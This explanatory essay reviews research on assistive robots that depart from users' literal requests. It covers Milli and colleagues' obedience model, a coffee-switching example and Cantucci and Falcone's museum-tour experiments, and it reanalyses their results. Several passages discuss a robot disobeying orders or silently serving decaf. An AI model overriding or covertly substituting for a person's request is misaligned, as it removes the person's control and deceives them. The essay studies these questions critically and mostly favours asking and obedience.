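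In the standard assistance game, though, the person knows θ. That assumption can hold for someone who values sleep but doesn't know that coffee disturbs hers, because her mistake is about a fact. But if she has never considered how much sleep matters to her, neither player knows the value the robot is supposed to learn.

### When an inferring robot does better than an obedient one

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that infers what a person wants with one that follows every order. In the paper's model, the person repeatedly orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. Each action has features, and θ sets how much she cares about each one. If the action is serving a drink, for example, a feature could be how alert the drink will leave her. She tends to order the better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

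They measure the robot's *obedience* by the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage*, written Δ, is the extra reward it earns on average compared with obeying:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. If its model is correct, a robot that picks the action with the highest expected reward does at least as well on average, because the ordered action is always one of its options. Milli and colleagues prove that the best inferring robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot gains by disobeying, and as it learns more about her, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her. It eventually gains most from people who make many mistakes, but this takes longer because their orders reveal less about what they want.

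The advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong model of the person. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots models with extra, irrelevant features and gave others models that lacked features the person cared about. The robots with extra features still did better than an obedient robot, and they obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model. The robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than an obedient robot.

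In the coffee example, suppose the robot's model includes only taste and sleep, both coffees taste the same to her, and the robot assumes she cares at least a little about sleep. However it weighs the two features, it will conclude that decaf is better for her and treat every order for regular coffee as a mistake. She ordered regular coffee for alertness, which the model leaves out. A robot that knows little about people's reasons will tend to judge them irrational, and may overrule them more often than a robot that understands them better.

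Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while it tests its model. Their robot uses *maximum likelihood*, which means it picks the θ that would make the orders it has seen most probable, without using a prior. If it has seen only one order, it will obey that order as long as some θ could make it the best choice. During the trial, the robot therefore considers each order on its own and checks whether it would have obeyed. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying every order after the trial. With a ten-order trial, this robot did better than one without this check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

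Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that the robot takes the same actions even if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. The theoretically optimal robot, which also uses a prior, may act differently if it misjudges this. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

The check can't detect a wrong model that explains all the orders, or mistakes that a person makes consistently. If she orders coffee every night because she blames her tiredness on the mattress, her orders all agree, and the robot will conclude that she doesn't care much about sleep. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't just rational with some random error, and cite Evans and colleagues' work on false beliefs and inconsistency as a step towards a better model.

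Their results also don't cover how people react to disobedience. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues) studied this in four online experiments. Participants told a robot avatar which of several boxes to collect, each worth a certain number of points, and some robots could disobey and take a different box. In a trust game afterwards, participants generally trusted a robot more if it had disobeyed to get them a better result than if it had disobeyed for the same result. The exception was when a robot disobeyed to prevent losses but did so unreliably. Participants could easily see from the points whether disobedience had helped them, whereas someone who sleeps well after a robot gives her decaf without telling her has no reason to credit the robot.

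Other studies conflict on whether people trust autonomous robots more or less. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that this is partly because researchers use "autonomy" to mean different things. They reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that defined the word or implied a definition. In 178 of these, it meant working without a human operator. Only three used it for the robot's own goal-directed involvement in the task, which is closer to what a robot does when it changes someone's order. So even if people trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the floor unattended, they may not want it to decide to postpone the cleaning.

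### Learning how far to trust its own judgement

The thresholds are useful only if the robot's probabilities are roughly right. If its camera is failing, it may mistake a closed laptop for an open one and become confident for no good reason. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021), in *Robot’s Self-Trust as Precondition for being a Good Collaborator*, argue that a robot also needs to assess its own ability to interpret people and situations. They call this *self-trust*. Their 2022 follow-up, *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, adds that a robot needs self-trust whether it reasons carefully about someone's mind or relies on shortcuts such as roles and stereotypes.

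How much the robot trusts its own inferences could change what it does. Suppose it calculates a probability of 0.95 that the woman wants to work, but its past record gives only a 70% chance that its reading of tonight's evidence is sound. If the reading is unsound, the robot has only her usual habits to go on, which put the probability that she wants to work at 0.3. The corrected probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.76. This is below the threshold of 0.83, so the robot asks, whereas without the correction it would have served the coffee straight away. If it had calculated 0.02, the corrected probability would be about 0.10, which is too high for it to serve decaf without asking.

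Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) tested the idea in a simulated experiment in *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*. The robot was supposed to consider goals the user had not declared and give help beyond the literal task, while its ability to perceive and model the user gradually got worse. They report that the robot could still keep the user highly satisfied because it learned how far to trust its own predictions.

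This is evidence that the mechanism can work in a simulation, but a real home gives the robot poorer feedback. It has to learn how accurate its guesses are from people's reactions, and someone who politely drinks the wrong coffee leads it to conclude that it guessed correctly. The problem is worse when the robot switches the coffee without saying so. If the woman never finds out about the decaf, she can't tell the robot that she needed to stay awake, and it may count her lack of complaint as a success. If the robot asks, it finds out what she wants tonight and whether its guess was right.

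A robot that no longer trusts its judgement needs a fallback. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a robot that loses confidence in its reading of the situation and so chooses not to act. That is sensible for a robot arm moving close to someone's face, but it would leave the woman in the kitchen without coffee. Following her order literally is a better fallback, if the robot heard it correctly. In the museum, obeying isn't a safe fallback if the faulty sensor is the one that monitors the visitor's heart. The robot should tell the visitor or the staff that it can no longer rely on the readings.

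### When to ask

The higher the stakes, the surer a robot should be before it acts without asking. Suppose the woman wants coffee because she may have to drive home late rather than work. If giving her decaf by mistake is worth −100 instead of −6, the robot should switch to decaf without asking only if the probability of a mistake is below about 0.009, down from 0.0625. But almost any request could lead to disaster in some unlikely way, so a robot that considers only the worst case will ask about almost everything.

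It also matters whether she can undo the robot's action. Both coffees need hot water, so the robot can put the kettle on before it asks, and she can send back a cup of decaf if it tells her what is in it. But she can't undo drinking regular coffee. A designer could let the robot take reversible steps immediately and have it ask before the first irreversible one. This saves time, but undoing steps takes work, as it did for the simulated user in Patel and Chernova's tests.

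Questions take the user's time and attention. If she loses c points by being interrupted, asking is better than serving regular coffee as long as c is less than 6(1 − p). At p = 0.63, the robot should ask if she would lose less than about 2.2 points. If she is in the middle of a video call and would lose 3, the robot should bring regular coffee without asking. With these values, it should never ask if she would lose more than about 4.4 points, however uncertain it is.

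This calculation covers a single evening, but her answer may be useful for months. If she says that she always works on weeknights, the robot can stop asking then, so a question in the first week is worth more than the table shows. If the robot keeps asking, it learns less from each question and probably annoys her more. Her trust in it can also change. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes research in which people's trust in a machine shifts over time with its performance, its transparency and their confidence in themselves. A designer who gives every question the same penalty ignores these changes.

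A robot that isn't confident enough to act can sometimes look for more evidence instead of asking, for example by checking a camera when a smoke alarm goes off. Looking is usually better when the missing fact is something the robot can quickly observe in the world. The robot could also check someone's calendar to learn their plans for tonight, but they may find a question less intrusive.

The user may not have authorised a change, even if it has a high expected value. Cantucci and Falcone treat acceptability as separate from usefulness, and define it as people recognising and agreeing with the robot's role. The woman could give permission in advance by telling the robot at breakfast to make decaf after eight in the evening unless she mentions work. Decaf would then be what she delegated, and the robot would not need to deceive her or ask each night. If she has not given permission, the designer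 can prevent the robot from serving decaf without telling her, even if that option has the highest expected value in the table.

A strict rule like this is easy for her to understand, and it protects her if the robot's model is wrong. But nobody can foresee every case, and someone who has collapsed can't answer a question, so a designer might agree a few emergency exceptions with the user in advance. For everything else, a new robot could start with something like Milli and colleagues' trial period, obeying her orders and telling her what it would have done differently. If it guesses well for a month, she might let it choose the coffee, or she might still prefer it to ask.

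## Testing the idea with a museum robot that changes the tour

Cantucci and Falcone tested critical help in two experiments with museum tours, a pilot with 26 people and a later study with 84. In both, people told a robot which period of art they liked best. The robot then showed them that period or changed the tour, and they rated the result.

The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid that researchers often use in studies like these. It stood next to a screen, asked questions, showed a virtual tour on it and read descriptions of the artworks aloud, but didn't lead anyone through the galleries. A reviewer of *Collaborative Autonomy* asked whether the robot had to be a humanoid. Cantucci and Falcone replied that people respond better to a robot in the room than to a virtual agent, but that they were mainly interested in how the robot makes decisions.

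### What the robot knows about the visitor

The robot has a *belief base*, which stores facts about its surroundings, general knowledge, and two models of other people's minds. The robot builds the first, a model of the visitor, during the visit. The second represents the curators who designed the exhibition. The programmers wrote it in advance, though the robot could in principle update it by talking to the curators.

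In the full design described in *Collaborative Autonomy*, the robot can record a visitor's age, education and tastes. Each belief it might adopt about her has a *suitability* value, which measures how well the belief fits that type of person, so the robot relies on stereotypes. To find active goals, it ranks the plans in its library by suitability and breaks ties in favour of the plan that achieves more goals. A more proactive setting would also allow over-help.

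The pilot used only a small part of this. The robot asked each visitor which period they liked most, which periods, if any, didn't interest them, and how much detail they wanted in the descriptions. It inferred that the visitor would probably like other periods in the same category as their favourite. The categories follow the art historian Giulio Carlo Argan and group Impressionism, Cubism and Surrealism together as modern art.

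The curators' model is just as simple in practice. Each period has a *relevance* rating of high, medium or low, based on how original its works are and how much they influenced the history of art, and a level of detail at which the curators want to present it. Cantucci and Falcone assume that the curators want to please the visitor, for instance by steering her to an important collection she doesn't know, and leave aside the moral question of what to do when the curators want something else.

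### How the robot chooses a tour

The robot checks six conditions, which Cantucci and Falcone label C1 to C6:

1. C1: if the visitor's favourite period has high relevance and comes with the level of detail she wants, show it.
2. C2: if it has high relevance but a different level of detail, show it anyway, at the curators' level.
3. C3: otherwise, search the periods she hasn't rejected for one in the same category, with high relevance and her level of detail.
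4. C4: failing that, accept a high-relevance period in the same category at any level of detail.
5. C5: failing that, take a period from the category just before or after hers, with the relevance level "immediately following" that of her favourite.
6. C6: failing that, pick at random from the periods she hasn't rejected.

The first two conditions produce literal help, and the rest produce what Cantucci and Falcone call critical help. So whether the visitor sees the period she asked for depends entirely on how relevant the curators rate it. If they rate it as medium, she won't see it, whatever she tells the robot about herself.

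Here is an invented museum with six tours, in the order in which the robot stores them:

| Tour | Category | Relevance | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek sculpture | Ancient | High | High |
| Roman portraits | Ancient | Medium | Low |
| Baroque | Early modern | High | Low |
| Expressionism | Modern | High | Low |
| Surrealism | Modern | High | High |
| Cubism | Modern | Medium | High |

Suppose a visitor likes Cubism, wants high detail and has rejected Greek sculpture. Cubism has only medium relevance, so C1 and C2 fail. Under C3, the robot chooses Surrealism, which is modern, highly relevant and available in high detail. If she had rejected Surrealism too, the robot would choose Expressionism under C4, with less detail than she wanted. If she had also rejected Expressionism, it would choose the Baroque under C5, assuming that "immediately following" means the next level up. If she had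 rejected the Baroque as well, only the Roman portraits would be left, and the robot would choose them under C6. A visitor who asked for Surrealism would get it in high detail, regardless of the level of detail she wanted.

This order makes sense because the robot gives up as little as possible at each step, but the published pseudocode doesn't follow it. The pseudocode takes the remaining periods one at a time, tests each against C3, C4 and C5, and stops at the first that passes any of them. For the Cubism visitor, the robot starts with the Roman portraits, which pass none, so it makes a provisional random choice and moves on. The Baroque passes C5, so the robot sends her there without testing Surrealism, the best match in the museum. If she had rejected the Baroque, the robot would have stopped at Expressionism, which comes just before Surrealism.

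So the visitor's tour can depend on the order in which somebody typed the list. An easy fix is to search the whole list for a C3 match before trying C4, and again for a C4 match before trying C5. Separately, a visitor who rejects every period except a favourite of medium relevance gets no tour, because the robot has nothing left to search.

The program that visitors used may not have had this fault. A reviewer asked to see the code, but Cantucci and Falcone replied that they were still developing it with a museum in Rome and that the pseudocode was enough. The results don't show whether the program had the fault either. Two people asked for Cubism in high detail. One got Neoclassicism in high detail and the other got Expressionism in medium detail. If both tours belong to the modern category, Neoclassicism was the better match for both people, and the fault could explain why one of them didn't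 get it. But that person may have rejected Neoclassicism, and the published tables don't list the rejected periods.

The tables also seem to conflict with the algorithm, in which each tour has a fixed level of detail. Expressionism and Romanticism each appear at medium detail for one visitor and low detail for another. Either the settings changed between visitors or the program did not work as described.

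### The 2022 pilot

Twenty men and six women, aged 25 to 75, took part in the pilot. They knew that the robot would choose the most suitable tour for them, but not that it might replace the period they named. After the tour, the robot asked them five questions, which they answered aloud on a scale from 1 to 5. Some may have rated its recommendation more kindly because they were answering the robot itself.

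Fifteen people got a different period and eleven got the one they asked for. Cantucci and Falcone printed every answer, so it is possible to compare the groups on questions that they didn't analyse:

| | Literal help (11 people) | Critical help (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction with the recommendation | 4.36 | 3.00 |
| Rated the recommendation 4 or 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Rated the recommendation 1 | 0 | 4 |
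| Mean surprise at the recommendation | 1.27 | 4.07 |
| Mean satisfaction with the quality of the artworks | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The 1.36-point gap in satisfaction with the recommendation is large, at more than one standard deviation, and chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.01). Cantucci and Falcone acknowledge that critical help risks disappointing people, but conclude that 73.3% of those who received it judged it positively. That figure, 11 of 15 people, includes four who gave a 3, the middle of the scale. Only seven, or 47%, rated the recommendation above the midpoint, compared with nine of the 11 people who got literal help. With so few people, the true share behind that 47% could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%.

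The average of 3 also makes the reaction look milder than it was. Nobody who got critical help gave a 2, but four people gave a 1. The robot pleased half of these visitors and badly annoyed a quarter of them, which is a different problem from leaving everybody lukewarm.

Some of the visitors who gave high ratings got something close to what they had asked for. The only person to give critical help a 5 had asked for the Baroque and got Caravaggio, a famous Baroque painter. Another visitor with the same swap gave it a 4, as did someone who asked for eighteenth-century sculpture and got eighteenth-century painting. Without these three, the average falls to 2.67, and only four of the remaining twelve rated the recommendation above the midpoint.

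The amount of detail may have mattered too. Four people got both a different period and less detail than they wanted, and three of them gave a 1. Two people in the literal group also got less detail, but both gave a 5. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, but a later study could vary the period and the detail separately.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the visitor's favourite period, rather than chance, determined which kind of help they got. All four people who asked for Cubism got something else, and all four who asked for sixteenth-century Italian painting got what they wanted. No period appears in both groups. People who like Cubism might be harder to please or have stronger views about what counts as a substitute.

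The ratings of the artworks count somewhat against this explanation. If the people who got critical help were harsher judges, they should have rated the artworks lower too, but the two groups gave almost the same average rating. I think the drop in satisfaction is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The same ratings provide no evidence that changing the tour benefited visitors. But they don't rule out a benefit, because these visitors never saw the tour they had asked for and might have liked its works less. To find out, the researchers would have needed people to take both tours.

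A reviewer wanted a comparison with people who used an audio guide or a tablet instead of a robot. Cantucci and Falcone answered that literal help served as the control. That control is fair for testing whether a robot should depart from a request, but it does not show whether visitors need the robot. Two journal articles and a workshop paper report the pilot, all based on the same 26 people.

### 84 visitors who took both tours

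For the second experiment, *Redefining User Expectations*, the researchers set up the robot in a room at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome, where people could stop after seeing the real exhibitions. The 84 volunteers were 49 men and 35 women, mostly aged 36 to 65. On average, they rated their knowledge of art slightly below the middle of the scale. The virtual museum held 344 artworks, spread evenly across the periods and unrelated to the exhibitions in the building.

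As before, the robot asked about favourite and less favoured periods and the level of detail. It also asked how many other people the visitor could tolerate in a room. Each visitor then took two tours, in an order that varied between visitors. The literal tour contained the most relevant works from the favourite period. For the critical tour, the robot could also choose works from other periods, and it weighed each work's relevance against how crowded its virtual room was. To imitate a crowd, the program covered parts of some pictures with visual noise and played background noise over the robot's descriptions.

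After each tour, visitors answered three questions. The first two used a scale from 1 to 5, and the third, about surprise, used a scale from −5 (a strong negative surprise) to 5 (a completely positive one).

| Mean rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's behaviour | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise | 3.25 | 3.49 |

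People rated the tour higher when the robot changed it, but they rated the robot's behaviour lower. The researchers had expected both ratings to rise. They analysed the answers with statistical models that allow for differences between individuals. On the models' logarithmic scale, the estimated effect of critical help on ratings of the tour was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.17), an increase of about 12%. The effect on ratings of the robot's behaviour was −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.04), a decrease of about 9%.

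The tour estimate is flawed because the model adjusts for how satisfied visitors were with the robot's behaviour. It compares tours as if visitors had been equally satisfied with the robot, but critical help itself lowered that satisfaction. The plain averages don't have this problem and still show a rise of 0.35 points. The surprise model makes the same adjustment, which may be why it estimates an effect of 0.76 when the averages differ by only 0.24.

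The gain also depended on which tour came first. People who started with critical help rated it higher than the literal tour that followed (p < 0.001). People who started with literal help showed no detectable difference between the two (p = 1.00 after correction for multiple tests). The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.003). The discussion in *Redefining User Expectations* contradicts the paper's own results by describing the gain as independent of the order.

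The gain could still be real, because the same pattern would appear if people were a bit bored by the second tour. Suppose critical help adds 0.35 points for everyone, and boredom takes 0.3 points off whichever tour comes second. People who start with critical help will then rate it 0.65 points above literal help, and people who start with literal help will rate critical help only 0.05 points higher. Averaging the two orders gives 0.35 again, which is why researchers vary the order.

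But contrast could also produce the pattern. After a tour of masterpieces from several centuries, a tour of one period may seem limited, though it might have seemed good to someone who saw it first. The simplest check is to compare only the first tours, since neither boredom nor contrast can affect those. The researchers have the data to test this but don't report doing so.

*Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2024) reports the same results from the same 84 visitors, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The researchers also measured trust and the effect of the robot's explanations in these sessions, but told a reviewer that they were saving those results for later articles.

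### Satisfaction with what, exactly?

Visitors rated the robot's behaviour by saying how satisfied they were with its choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed at the beginning of the interaction". A literal tour fits those habits almost by definition. A visitor could think the robot had chosen cleverly and still give it a lower score because the tour matched her stated habits less closely. The lower rating is therefore weak evidence that people objected to the robot taking the initiative.

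A reviewer asked how this question differed from the one about the tour. The researchers responded by renaming the measure from "performance" to "behaviour" and explaining that it concerned how the robot reached its decision, regardless of what people thought of the outcome. The visitors had already answered by then, and the question they heard did not mention how the robot decided.

The gap on a very similar question in the pilot was 1.36 points, four times the 0.34 points here. One likely reason is that the pilot's robot replaced the visitor's favourite period, while the later robot could keep some of it and add works from elsewhere. A visitor who loves Cubism will probably mind a few Surrealist works less than a tour with no Cubism. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in other ways too, but it suggests that a robot should try adding to a request before replacing any of it.

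### Did the robot infer anything?

The researchers see the higher tour ratings as a sign that the robot met visitors' unstated needs, but there are at least two simpler explanations.

The critical tour may have had better pictures. The literal robot had to choose all ten works from a single period. If the museum's 344 works were divided evenly among 20 periods, each period would have about 17, and the tour would use more than half of them. The critical robot could choose from almost the whole collection, so it could leave out the weaker works even if it knew nothing about the visitor.

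The other is that people could see and hear the critical tour better. The robot steered it away from crowded rooms, where the program obscured the pictures and drowned out the descriptions. Most people would prefer a clear picture to a partly hidden one, whatever their taste in art.

The robot adjusted for how much crowding each visitor could tolerate, but it learned this by asking, so it needed no theory of mind beyond remembering the answer. The comparison may also understate how useful literal help can be, because the literal robot ignored a preference the visitor had just stated. A good literal assistant would surely have looked for quieter rooms within her favourite period.

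The only real inference left is that the visitor would enjoy highly relevant works from outside her favourite period. The robot assumed this about everybody, as a museum does when it prints a leaflet of highlights, so the assumption doesn't show that the robot understood her in particular.

*Redefining User Expectations* argues that a robot that adapted to physical conditions but not to the visitor's mind could make choices unrelated to her expectations and leave her dissatisfied. That may be true, but no visitor took such a tour. The article also cites an experiment by Maroto-Gómez and colleagues that comes closer to the right comparison. Their robot chose activities either at random or by predicting what the user would like, and people preferred the predicted activities. But random choice is a weak baseline, and choosing the same popular activity for everyone would be a stronger one.

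### An experiment that could tell

A better experiment would separate the wider choice of works, the quieter rooms, the visitor's stated preferences and the robot's inference. It could randomly assign visitors to one of five tours:

| Tour | How the robot chooses the works |
|---|---|
| Requested | The best works from the favourite period |
| Highlights | The best works in the museum, in quiet rooms, the same for everyone |
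| Stated | The best fit to everything the visitor said, including crowding, with no guesses |
| Personal | The stated preferences plus the robot's inference about what else she would like |
| Swapped | A personal tour that the robot made for someone else who gave the same answers |

If the highlights tour does as well as the personal one, better content is enough to explain the museum results. The most important comparison is between the personal and swapped tours. Both groups see the same set of tours, and the only difference is whether the robot made the tour for the person taking it. If people like their own tour no better than a stranger's, the robot's inference has added nothing.

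This comparison needs a robot that has more information about the visitor than her answers provide. In the pilot, two people who gave the same answers would normally get the same tour, so swapping their tours would change nothing. A new robot could gather some evidence that isn't in the visitor's request by watching which pictures she lingers over during a short warm-up, or by asking what she enjoyed in the exhibition she has just left.

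The study would also need more people. If ratings vary as much as they did in Rome, researchers would need about 140 visitors in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 points. If inference accounts for only half of that difference, they would need about 570 in each group. Giving each person two tours would reduce these numbers but bring back the problem of order, unless the tours were several days apart. Someone other than the robot should collect the ratings.

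The researchers should measure how accurately the robot inferred the visitor's interests, as well as her satisfaction straight after the tour, because she can enjoy a tour even if the robot inferred her interests wrongly. Before the tour, the robot could predict how likely she is to enjoy each of several works, including some it doesn't plan to show her, and record those predictions. She would later rate all of the works without knowing the predictions.

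The robot's predictions have to be more accurate than predictions based only on general popularity. Suppose 80% of visitors like a certain painting. A robot that predicts a 0.8 chance of liking it for everyone will be right on average but can't tell one visitor from another. Its average squared error will be 0.16. If it predicts 0.85 for the people who turn out to like the painting and 0.6 for those who don't, the error falls to 0.09. That improvement would show that the robot had learned something about individuals.

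Researchers should also ask the visitor about the change later, when she knows what she missed. A week after the tour, they could show her the tour she originally asked for and ask whether she would want the robot to make the same change again. A visitor who enjoyed half an hour with the Surrealists may feel differently when she learns that the museum did have a Cubist room.

A visitor's later choices would be stronger evidence than her ratings. The researchers could recruit people with annual passes and let them choose, on their next visit, between a robot that follows requests and one that may change them. If people rate the changed tours highly but then choose the robot that follows requests, they were probably being polite, or they enjoyed the surprise once and don't want another. The researchers should also report how many people in each group gave the lowest rating, since a higher average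 could hide a minority who were unhappy with the change because they had come to see one particular thing.

A single questionnaire at the end of a tour could record a fall in trust but miss a later recovery. In *When Robots Say No*, a 2025 conference paper, people's trust fell when a robot declined to help them. The fall was similar whether or not the robot explained why, but trust recovered better over time if the robot had explained.

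## Telling the person and taking correction

If a robot concludes that something other than the literal request would serve a person better, it must still decide what to tell her and when. Suppose that tonight the coffee drinker's laptop is shut and her alarm is set for five in the morning. The robot infers that she wants to sleep early and would be better off with decaf. It can handle this in four ways.

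| Form | What the robot does | What it tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Brings decaf | "Here's your coffee." |
| Act and explain | Brings decaf | "This is decaf. You've set an alarm for five, so I thought you'd want to sleep early. I can make you a regular one." |
| Propose and wait | Makes nothing yet | "You've set an alarm for five. Would you like decaf, so you can sleep early?" |
| Do the literal task and mention the alternative | Brings regular coffee | "Here's your coffee. It's regular, but I can make decaf if you want to sleep early." |

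The time lost depends on how often the robot is right. Say she takes ten seconds to answer a question and the robot takes four minutes to make another cup. Proposing decaf takes ten seconds every evening. Making decaf and explaining why loses four minutes when she doesn't want it and almost no time when she does, so it saves time over proposing only if the robot is wrong on fewer than about 4% of evenings. If the robot serves regular coffee and mentions decaf, she loses four minutes whenever she accepts the suggestion. She may drink the regular coffee anyway because it is already in her hand, and then sleep worse.

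The person has the most control when the robot proposes and waits, because she chooses before it has made anything. Doing exactly what she asked also respects her choice. If the robot acts silently, she has no say. If it acts and explains, she can still refuse, but she has to send back a drink it has just made, and some people will drink it to avoid the fuss.

If the robot switches her to decaf without telling her, her trust in it won't fall until she finds out, and then she has reason to doubt every cup it has brought her. She will probably lose less trust over a mistake the robot explains, since she can see how it went wrong. But if the robot proposes or mentions decaf every night, she will stop listening.

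The timing of an explanation also limits its usefulness. Cantucci and Falcone distinguish explanations that help shape how the robot takes on the task from those that come with or after the result. The woman can improve the plan only in the first case. This timing matters most when she can't undo the result, as with a non-refundable train ticket.

### An explanation the user can check

Cantucci and Falcone want the robot to base its explanation on the goals and interests it attributed to the user, how it prioritized them and the kind of help it chose. They don't include the evidence for those attributions in the explanation, and without it the user has little to check.

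The robot's explanation for the decaf has three parts: the goal it inferred (she wants to sleep early), its evidence (the alarm) and the resulting change (decaf instead of regular). If the robot mentions only the change, she can't tell whether it misread her or ran out of regular coffee. If it adds the goal, she may agree that she'd like more sleep, as most people would, without noticing that the robot guessed wrong about tonight. If it also mentions the alarm, she can reply that the alarm is for her husband, who has an early flight.

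The evidence the robot cites must also be what changed its plan. A designer can test this by deleting the alarm from the robot's records and running the planner again. If the robot still chooses decaf, its explanation was false. The risk of a false explanation is greatest when a language model writes it afterwards, because the model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. It is safer for the robot to save its reasons when it decides and read them back later.

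A robot can unsettle people by telling them the evidence for its inferences, because this reveals how much it has noticed. Tewari and Lindgren (2022), in *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, showed 20 people recorded conversations between actors and a Nao robot in a home. Two of the younger viewers found the robot a bit scary when it immediately knew where the newspaper was, because they realised it had been watching the whole time. But a robot that doesn't share its evidence is still watching, and the user has less chance to object.

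People may also need to know what the robot will do next. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), six blind people walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When the robot stopped, a language model described the obstacle, for example a cone or a small crowd facing away. The descriptions didn't cover whether the robot was still looking for a way round or needed the person's help, so people had to work this out from its movements. One woman learned that small shuffles back and forth meant it was searching.

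### What a correction should change

The woman can reject the decaf for several reasons, and each calls for a different change to the user model.

| Her reply | What the robot should update |
|---|---|
| "The alarm is for my husband." | Whose alarm it is, and anything it concluded from thinking it was hers |
| "I'm working tonight." | Her goal for tonight, but not her usual habits |
| "I do want to sleep, but decaf tastes awful." | Her taste in drinks, but not her goal |
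| "Don't change my drinks without asking." | What it has permission to do, but not its beliefs about her |

A robot that stored all four replies as "prefers regular coffee" would bring her the right drink tomorrow, but it might still treat her husband's alarm as hers and cancel her evening plans next week. It can avoid this if it stores each conclusion with the evidence for it. If she just says "no", the robot can't determine which entry to change. It could ask whether she means only tonight, or leave its model mostly unchanged until she refuses again.

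People seem to care more about controlling what a robot does with their personal information than about being told what it does. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) describes an online study with 200 participants and four versions of a coaching robot. A version that told people little about how it used their information but let them control this got an average rating of 4.17 for privacy appropriateness. A version that told them a lot but gave them no control got 2.94. The study tested only four of the eight possible combinations of transparency, control and proactivity, so it can't fully separate their effects. Still, participants felt much more in control of their information with either version that offered control than with either version that didn't.

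### Silence and compliance

If the woman drinks the decaf without comment, her silence is only weak evidence that she is happy with the change. Suppose the robot had put the probability that she is happy at 60%, and that she complains only 30% of the time when she is unhappy. Her silence raises that probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 68%. A robot that assumed unhappy people always complain would raise it to 100%.

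Ten silent evenings in a row would bring the figure to about 98% if each were independent evidence, but they probably aren't. If she keeps quiet because she hates complaining, she will do so every night, and the tenth silence adds almost nothing to the first.

The guide robot is a real example of silence not meaning agreement. Depending on the session, participants in Hata and colleagues' study acted on between 24% and 71% of the robot's alerts about obstacles. Some of the low figures came from the robot repeating its alert about the same obstacle, but participants also often did nothing because they were waiting to see whether the robot would solve the problem. If it had learned from their silence that they were content to stand there, it would have left them stuck.

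People also stay silent when they want help. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) reports that people working with a robot hesitated to ask another person for help, and that this hurt both their performance and their experience. Eleven participants expected unprompted help from a robot to be useful, and nine expected it to reassure them. These were predictions, and people may feel differently when they receive the help.

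Compliance can also mislead a robot, because people may do what it asks without thinking the request is reasonable. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues asked 33 people to imagine visiting a friend's empty house, where a Pepper robot met them and asked to see identification. Twenty-five showed it. They may have trusted the robot, or they may have gone along because they were in an experiment.

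Fallahi and colleagues told about half the participants that the robot was autonomous and the rest that a person was controlling it, although a person controlled it in both cases. They found no clear difference in compliance between the two groups. People who thought the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 against 5.16), but the other three trust ratings didn't differ significantly, so the difference in sincerity may be due to chance.

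### When unrequested help backfires

Unrequested help can make people feel less competent. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this with written scenarios about software, not robots. In their first experiment, 761 American workers imagined preparing a client presentation. In the scenario, they either asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, or one of the two offered it without being asked. The workers then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for *self-threat*.

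| Helper | Self-threat when they asked | Self-threat when they didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for, whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague. For ChatGPT the increase was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. People were also less willing to accept ChatGPT's help when they hadn't asked for it (4.91, against 5.43 when they had).

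In the second experiment, with 571 people, an imaginary PowerPoint assistant either waited for a request, offered to help and asked whether to proceed, or produced a draft without asking. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when the assistant waited, 2.93 when it offered and 2.84 when it acted without asking. Self-threat was higher with both kinds of unrequested help than with help on request, but Harari and Amir found no significant difference between offering and acting.

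This result suggests that asking politely won't stop a suggestion from hurting if it implies that the person can't look after herself. It doesn't show that a home robot may as well act without asking. The assistant that acted only attached a draft, which the user could ignore, while a robot that swaps someone's coffee replaces what she wanted. A client presentation also reflects on a person's ability in a way that a drink doesn't.

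People can also resent help because it takes a choice away from them, which psychologists call *reactance*. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) explains that when something threatens a freedom people believe they have, even if only an attempt at persuasion, they become motivated to get it back. This differs from the threat to competence that Harari and Amir measured. A woman who knows that the robot respects her judgement may still order regular coffee because it keeps recommending decaf.

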